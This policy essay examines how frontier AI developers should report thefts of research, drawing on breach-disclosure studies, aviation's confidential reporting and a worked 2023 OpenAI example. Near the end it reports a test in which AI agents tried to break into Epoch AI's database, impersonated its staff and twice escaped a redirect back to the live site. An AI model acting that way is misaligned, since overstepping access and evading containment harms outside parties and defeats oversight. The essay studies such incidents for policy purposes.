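Investors seem to react to breaches. In *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2017. In the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares did 0.84 per cent worse on average than expected. The shortfall was 1.09 per cent if the attackers took financial information such as card numbers, but it was not statistically significant if they took only other personal data. In the published version, the researchers add that the theft of financial information cost shareholders much more than the company's direct expenses.

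Compared with similar companies, the victims' boards also became more likely to increase their oversight of risk after an attack, and bonuses made up a smaller share of the chief executive's pay. But the companies had disclosed every attack in the sample, so the study cannot show whether they were responding to the publicity or to the attack itself. It also covers only attacks in which hackers took personal data, so it offers no direct evidence about stolen research.

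Only 29 companies made the mandatory filing between December 2023, when the four-day rule for listed companies took effect, and 21 May 2026, according to a count by the law firm Debevoise described in ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Another 50 made voluntary filings about incidents they did not consider material or had not yet assessed. Most of the incidents that companies first disclosed voluntarily were never found to be material.

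Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found a similar pattern between April 2024 and early 2025, with 15 mandatory filers and 26 voluntary ones. The law firm links the pattern to official guidance from May 2024 that companies should use the mandatory form only for material incidents. Both numbers are small for a market with thousands of listed companies, perhaps because serious attacks are rare or because companies are reluctant to call an attack material.

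The rule has led companies to disclose incidents sooner after discovering them, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington. Their first statements are now shorter and less specific, but companies update more of them. Share prices react more strongly to these filings than to other announcements of similarly severe breaches. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found that prices fell on average after mandatory filings, especially at smaller companies.

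Investors appear to care less about general descriptions of security. The same rule requires companies to explain each year how they manage cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of these explanations from 2024 and found that investors were indifferent to them, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*. None of these studies measures whether the rule has made companies more secure.

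### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The airline pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the reports. NASA had experts on human error and no power to punish pilots, so it took over collecting the reports in 1976.

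Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, anyone who works in aviation can send NASA a report about a mistake or hazard, including a near miss. Analysts read it and may contact the sender for details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they also alert the FAA and others who can fix it. The FAA pays for the system but does not learn who sent the reports.

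A pilot who has broken a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by sending a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Federal regulations also forbid the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone (NASA, 2016). Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

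By 2017 people had sent in more than 1,485,000 reports, and the system had issued over 6,350 alerts, according to NASA (2017). This record, compared with that of the FAA's failed programme, is strong evidence that a neutral recipient and limited immunity persuade people to report. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents, because flying has become much safer since 1976 for other reasons too. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

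The system also depends on having enough staff to read the reports. Its director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that its funding had not increased since 1997. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but could fully process only 20 per cent.

### Sharing among competitors

Companies in many industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which the US government began to encourage in 1998. A bank that finds malicious software in an email can send the centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the software, and other banks can then block both. The centre can leave out the attacked bank's name. Each warning carries a label showing how widely recipients may share it.

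These centres keep most of their exchanges private, so outsiders know little about how much each member contributes. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, exchanges such technical details with companies and other agencies. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that few participants contributed information and that much of it was not useful enough. A second report in 2024 found that the volume of shared information had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a large contributor had stopped sharing.

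A company receives the warnings whether or not it contributes, so it can leave the work to others. Contributing also takes staff time and may expose the company to embarrassment or lawsuits. In 2015 Congress gave companies legal protection for sharing this kind of information, but participation was low afterward, so the protection was evidently not enough.

### What applies to AI developers

The fall of about 6 per cent in identity theft does not show what a similar law would achieve for AI developers, because a company cannot cancel stolen research the way a person can cancel a stolen card. The benefit of telling a regulator is more likely to extend to AI, since an agency could look for the intruder or warn other companies. This is only a reasonable guess, because Kesari could not establish why telling regulators reduced identity theft.

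Pressure from customers would probably be weak. If Home Depot's shoppers stayed after their card details were stolen, few ChatGPT users would leave because someone had copied OpenAI's research notes. Investors might care more, but the share price studies cannot show whether they would. A company that expects disclosure to lower its share price also has a reason to decide that a theft was not material.

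Anonymity is difficult with so few frontier developers, because even the size of a computing cluster may be enough for rivals to tell which company a report came from. But aviation's reports come from individuals, and a developer with thousands of employees could still have a system that hides who wrote each report. Such a system would suit weaknesses and near misses, like the lax controls that OpenAI's staff complained about before the 2023 breach. It would suit the breach itself less well, because that was a matter for the police.

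Companies should find it easier to share warnings when there are few of them, since each can see whether the others contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its members compete directly and will not want to reveal their research, but they can usually explain how an intruder got in without doing so.

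Unlike aviation hazards, a foreign intelligence service can react to what investigators publish. If it learns that a victim has noticed an intrusion, it may erase its traces or change its methods, which is a reason to report confidentially at first and publish later. States also tend to attack several companies in the same field, so a prompt warning could be especially valuable to other developers. But a small improvement in routine security, like the one that followed California's law, would do little to stop a capable state.

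It would also be hard to tell whether a reporting duty for AI developers was working. Reported thefts would probably rise at first, because companies would have to disclose cases they now keep quiet. With only a few developers and perhaps a few thefts a year, researchers would have no realistic chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Romanosky and colleagues found.

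## Who should be told of a breach, how soon and on what terms?

A frontier developer that discovers a theft of important research should tell the government in confidence within about three days, help warn other developers soon afterwards, and publish a short account once it has fixed the security flaw. Most proposals for AI incident reporting deal with models that misbehave, so lawmakers would have to adapt them to cover theft by a person.

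### Law enforcement

The FBI has powers that a victim lacks, but it needs to hear of a breach early, because hosting companies delete old records and a thief can sell a file in minutes. In *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement*, Ellis (2021) proposed a single duty to report breaches to the federal government, with incentives for companies to report while officials could still help.

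A company that reports a breach to the FBI has to use staff time and give up some control, and the FBI may achieve nothing. But the company can't easily predict whether reporting will help, because it cannot see the bureau's records of other attacks.

### A specialist agency

An agency with technical staff, such as CISA, can compare breaches at several developers and judge how much the stolen methods are worth. It can also brief the officials who control chip exports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

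The agency might not be able to act on the reports it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that requiring companies to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. Skilled responders are already scarce. In November 2026, Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll were turning away some victims because AI-enabled attacks had raised demand so much, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026).

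*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests giving officials dedicated resources to protect and analyse what developers send them. This should be affordable for reports of theft, because there are few frontier developers and a small team could probably read every report.

A single report from the company should reach both the police and the agency. The federal critical infrastructure law of 2022 requires CISA to pass reports to other relevant agencies within 24 hours, and a reporting duty for AI developers could work the same way.

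### Other developers

Warning other developers of a breach lets them repair the same weakness and search their records for the same intruder. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, dangerous capabilities and threats of unauthorised access to their models. They may exchange attackers' methods and the technical traces they leave, and recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

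The agreement might not cover a repeat of the 2023 breach, because it refers to access to models, whereas the hacker got into a discussion forum. A member could still share how the hacker got in if the same method threatened a model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear.

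Competitors could exploit a warning, for instance by telling a victim's customers that its security is poor. An agency could reduce this problem by passing on the warning without naming the company. Competitors might still guess the name, but they would learn only about a flaw.

The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. If Congress let it lapse, company lawyers would probably advise sharing less at a time when the government wanted companies to share more. In July the White House had announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information about software flaws (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*,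 2026).

### Investors and business partners

Investors want to know if a company has lost part of its lead over competitors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) asks the SEC to define which AI incidents listed companies should disclose, such as systematic model failures and major outages. Guidance along those lines would leave the theft of research to be covered only by the existing cybersecurity rule, which does not apply to private companies.

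A business partner may need to know about a breach more urgently than a shareholder. In 2023 Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, supplied its computers and had rights to use its technology. An intruder at OpenAI could have been looking for a way into Microsoft's systems, or for research that Microsoft was helping to pay for.

Telling investors about a breach is a poor substitute for telling a government agency. Investors may prefer silence if the news would lower the value of their shares, and telling more people makes a leak more likely. A large investor can demand prompt notice in its contract, so the law needs to require such notice only where a breach could spread to a partner's systems or expose the partner's information.

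### The public

Voters and lawmakers decide how much security to demand from AI companies, so they need to know how often it fails. Publicity also puts pressure on the agency. If all reports stayed secret, nobody outside the agency could tell whether officials had acted on them.

Publicizing a breach does some harm to the company's reputation. An opponent of public disclosure could add that the public can do little with the information, which is a good reason to tell the public last. A delay of two or three months does little harm to a debate about security standards, but permanent silence keeps the case out of that debate.

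### Proposals written for misbehaving AI

In September 2026 the AI policy think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief in which Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations in response to control incidents such as the intrusion at Hugging Face. Kara argues that thorough investigations can show why AI systems misbehave, but that current rules do not ensure that companies report such incidents, let outsiders investigate them or share the lessons.

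| GovAI's recommendation | Would it help after a theft of research? |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | Yes, if the rule leaves out the many attacks that fail early |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Yes, because much secret research concerns unreleased models |
| Investigate serious cases independently | Yes; no outsider is known to have checked OpenAI's account of 2023 |
| Trace actions more reliably to the AI agent behind them | Only if the thief used an agent |
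| Specify what data developers must keep | Yes, because without records nobody can tell which posts an intruder read |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Yes, though a victim of theft has less to fear from lawsuits |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Yes, since other developers may have the same flaw |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, makes a broader case for reporting. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are meant to produce that evidence. The report urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

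Its examples are models that found software flaws or got into outside databases. The reasoning applies at least as well to theft, because officials studying how thieves get into AI companies have almost no public cases to learn from. Other states could also copy a change in California, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) is more of a guide for people writing such rules. It draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and sets out seven choices:

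- the goal of the policy;
- who sends and who receives reports;
- which types of incident count;
- whether harm must already have happened;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether the sender can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

Theft raises all seven questions, but it fits awkwardly with the paper's working definition of an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. The harm from stolen research may appear years later in somebody else's model, where nobody can trace it. A rule about theft works better if it depends on what the thief could access.

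One incident-management system could handle both attacks on AI systems and harm from those systems' own unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report from a May 2026 workshop attended by more than 400 people, covers both but leaves information sharing for future work.

### Which thefts and near misses should count

A reporting duty limited to model weights would be easy to apply, but it would not have covered the 2023 theft. Extending the duty to every internal message would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports.

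One solution is for the rule to cover any research that the company restricts to named employees, so that staff don't have to estimate its value during an emergency. A company could restrict less research to avoid reporting, but this would weaken its legal position, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A worse problem is that the rule may not have covered the posts on OpenAI's forum, because employees from across the company apparently used it.

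A reporting rule would be better if it covered model weights and any unpublished research that could substantially help someone else train a frontier model. If the company does not yet know what the intruder read, it should assume they read everything they could access, and it can correct the report later.

GovAI wants developers to be required to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, because too many reports could hide the serious ones and broad rules could discourage early warnings. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, but the worry is reasonable. Developers probably block hostile emails every day, like those SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024, and an agency has little use for a notice about each one.

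Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's code repository was much more serious, even though the researchers meant no harm. A sensible rule would require a report whenever an outsider gets into a system that holds important secrets, whether or not the company can prove that anything was copied. Developers could report blocked attempts through their own channel.

### When the clock should start

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single standard that gives companies 72 hours to report "verified, significant incidents" after confirming them. But the company decides when to confirm an incident. Suppose that in 2023 OpenAI noticed a strange login on 3 April, had good reason two days later to believe that an intruder had read secret research, and got confirmation from outside experts three weeks after that. The 72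 hours would start only with the experts' confirmation, around 26 April.

| What starts the clock | Date (invented) | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The first strange login | 3 April | 6 April |
| Reasonable belief that an intruder reached secret research | 5 April | 8 April |
| Confirmation by outside experts | 26 April | 29 April |

The earliest starting point would produce many false alarms, since most strange logins have innocent explanations. The latest would give the thief three more weeks to sell the posts and erase evidence. Reasonable belief, the test in New York's RAISE Act, is a good compromise.

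The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if the law assumes the company has already analysed the cause. A brief first notice avoids this problem. It should contain only what the company knows so far, and honest mistakes in it should carry no penalty.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company never notices the intrusion, so a duty to report needs a duty to keep records of who opened which files and messages. Developers also hear about some failures from outsiders, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to set up a channel for incoming reports. The agencies wrote this advice for control incidents, but a researcher who finds a way into a company's forum needs the same channel.

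### What a report should contain, and who may read it

The first notice could fit on one page. It would give the date of discovery, the systems the intruder reached, the kind of information those systems held, whether the intruder still has access, and technical traces such as internet addresses. A fuller report a month later would explain how the intruder got in, how long they had access, what they copied and what the company knows about them.

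Neither report needs to include the stolen research. Officials may need to know that a post described an unpublished way to cut training costs by a third, but they do not need the method. Leaving it out limits the damage if somebody steals the report.

A standard form for reporting breaches would save time. In 2023 a federal report to Congress recommended one that any agency could adopt, along with a single website for all reports, because existing rules had become a confusing "hodgepodge" (Insurance Journal, 2023). AI incidents do not yet have a common standard, and *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that disclosures will be unreliable without one. The paper also argues that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that cheaper reporting and strict rules on conflicts of interest could reduce this incentive.

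At first, only the agency and the FBI should receive the full report, along with intelligence agencies if a foreign state may be involved. The law should exempt the report from public records requests, as California law already does. Congressional committees could receive a confidential annual count of reports, so that they would notice if reports rose and officials did nothing.

### Candour and liability

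Hoefer points out that the most useful reports also create the most legal risk for the company. A candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help people prevent the next incident, but they can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show that the company was at fault.

Companies have good reason to worry that they will have to hand over breach investigations to people suing them. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it the security firm Mandiant's report on its data breach. Because of this risk, a company's lawyers may ask investigators to put less in writing.

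A safe harbour could help. GovAI proposes trying one out, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The terms should not let a company excuse years of negligence by filing a report.

The 2022 infrastructure law has a good solution. Once its reporting duty applies, plaintiffs will not be able to use a company's report as evidence, but they can still seek the underlying logs and emails. Reporting therefore won't leave a company worse off, but it won't protect a careless company either.

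In November 2026 the White House task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Accounts differ on whom this would protect. Newsroom America describes companies affected by AI-driven attacks, while LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. A developer whose information was stolen by a human hacker might get no protection under either description. The offer covers only voluntary reports, so a compulsory duty to report would need its own safe harbour.

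Hoefer was writing mainly about control incidents. The conflict is milder for theft because few outsiders have grounds to sue when the developer is the main victim. The exceptions are misled investors, partners whose secrets were in the stolen files, and officials enforcing a security promise the company broke. Protecting the report would therefore do the public little harm.

### Penalties for silence

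A company that cares only about money will report a breach if reporting costs less than the expected fine for not reporting. If reporting costs *C* and the chance of getting caught is *p*, the fine must be larger than *C*/*p*.

| Cost of reporting (all figures invented) | Chance of getting caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, mostly from lawsuits and lost business | 20% | More than $50 million |
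| $2 million, with a safe harbour and a confidential report | 20% | More than $10 million |
| $2 million, with strong whistleblower protection as well | 50% | More than $4 million |

California's maximum fine of $1 million would be too low in every row. The calculation leaves out the embarrassment of being caught, which could matter more than the fine, but it shows why safe harbours and penalties should be combined. A safe harbour reduces what a company loses by disclosing a breach, so a moderate fine is enough to discourage hiding one.

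*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and suggests independent auditors could help detect it. Auditors would need access to security records, which the assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic may not have.

### The case against a duty

A breach report can help other hackers by describing a flaw they could exploit, and news of a successful theft suggests that a company is worth attacking. Waiting to publish until the flaw is fixed removes most of the first danger, though other companies may still have the same flaw. Even a confidential report can leak. In January 2024 a hacker got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that anyone had copied them. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to try to steal a collection of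 reports from every leading AI developer.

Because of that risk, the agency should keep the reports on an isolated system, and the first notice should not describe an unrepaired flaw in detail unless officials need the details to help.

A duty to report breaches could also discourage companies from looking for them. A developer that searches its records thoroughly may find something it has to report, while a careless one finds nothing and stays within the law. Requiring companies to keep records would help, but it would not ensure that their security teams examine them closely. The best protection is the company's own interest in keeping its research secret, which is stronger than its interest in guarding other people's data.

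Reporting also creates paperwork, and LSE's *Defragmenting cybersecurity regulations* (2026) argues that overlapping and inconsistent rules divert money and attention from defence. The engineers who know most about a breach are usually the ones trying to stop it, and briefing lawyers takes them away from that work. This is a strong argument against adding another separate form, but a weaker one against a single report that satisfies several authorities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes incident reporting, would override state law in three specific areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

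Reporting a breach would burden smaller companies most. OpenAI has lawyers and a security department, but a start-up with 30 employees might have neither. Exempting every small company would leave a gap, because a start-up can invent a method worth stealing. Small companies could instead send the one-page notice and let the agency decide whether to ask for more.

The benefits are uncertain too. Laws requiring notice when personal data is stolen have had modest effects at best, and nobody has tested a similar duty for stolen research. But a short confidential notice takes little effort, so it would be worthwhile even if it only occasionally prevented or limited a serious theft. The case for a long, detailed report within days, or for immediate publication, is much weaker.

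### Could voluntary disclosure be enough?

Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that good practice usually comes before regulation. In the nineteenth century, insurers paid Lloyd's Register to find out which ships were likely to sink. In 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices, and American workplace law later adopted some of the resulting standards.

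Neely's modern example began in October 2026, when the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one. Both organisations published accounts, although they had no legal duty to. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave, and Epoch proposed minimum standards for such tests.

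Neely explains that this worked because each organisation knew the other would publish. There is no such pressure when research is stolen, because the thief has every reason to stay quiet. Voluntary disclosure therefore works best for control incidents that affect outsiders, and worst for cases like the 2023 breach.

Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure to disclose breaches. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that frontier developers would own together. The insurer would set standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each member would want to know about the others' failures because its own money would be at risk.

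Such an insurer could supplement a legal duty to report thefts, but it would not replace one. It could require members to report thefts as a condition of cover, and it could start work before Congress agrees on a law. But it would protect its members' money, while much of the possible harm from stolen research would fall on other people, and it would have no power to question a suspect.

### A duty applied to the 2023 breach

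Suppose the following rules had been in force in April 2023. A developer must send CISA a confidential notice within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an outsider accessed important unpublished research. CISA passes the notice to the FBI within a day and warns other developers once the flaw is fixed. After 30 days, the developer sends a fuller report and tells any partner whose systems or information might be at risk. It publishes a summary within 60 days of the fix, unless investigators ask for more time.

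The dates below are invented. They continue the example of the strange login and assume that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 10 April.

| Date in 2023 | Who hears | What they learn | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | CISA | An outsider got into the staff forum and could read posts about AI design; the internet addresses the outsider used | Help check that the intruder has gone; compare the addresses with other attacks |
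| 9 April | The FBI | The contents of the same notice | Ask hosting companies to keep their records; look for links to a foreign state |
| 14 April | Other AI developers | The type of flaw and the addresses, without OpenAI's name | Repair the flaw; search their own records |
| 5 May | CISA and the FBI | How the hacker got in, which posts were within reach, and why OpenAI believes the hacker acted alone | Test that belief; estimate the value of the posts; brief officials on export controls |
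| 5 May | Microsoft | How the breach might affect its own systems | Check connected accounts; ask OpenAI for better security |
| 9 June | The public | That a hacker read internal research discussions but took no customer data, and that OpenAI has fixed the flaw | Question OpenAI and its regulators; take the breach into account when choosing a supplier |

Under these rules, the public would have learned of the breach almost 13 months before *The New York Times* reported it, but only after the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where Altman testified. CISA would have had the fuller report by the hearing and could have briefed the senators in confidence, but it would not have had to.

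The notice of 8 April matters most because it would have reached the government while hosting companies probably still had the records linked to the addresses and the hacker might still have had the only copy of the posts.

Some of this might have failed. The addresses could have led to a rented server and a false name, and CISA in 2023 had few people who could judge the value of an unpublished training method. OpenAI would also have had to write two reports while repairing its systems and dealing with the aftermath of the ChatGPT bug.

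If the executives were right about the hacker, the duty would have taken up some staff time at OpenAI and brought a few days of bad publicity in June. Investigators would also have had a chance to discover if the executives were wrong while the stolen methods were still new. And if OpenAI had a second incident later in 2023, as Aschenbrenner's account suggests, CISA could have compared the two reports and asked whether the first repair had been enough.
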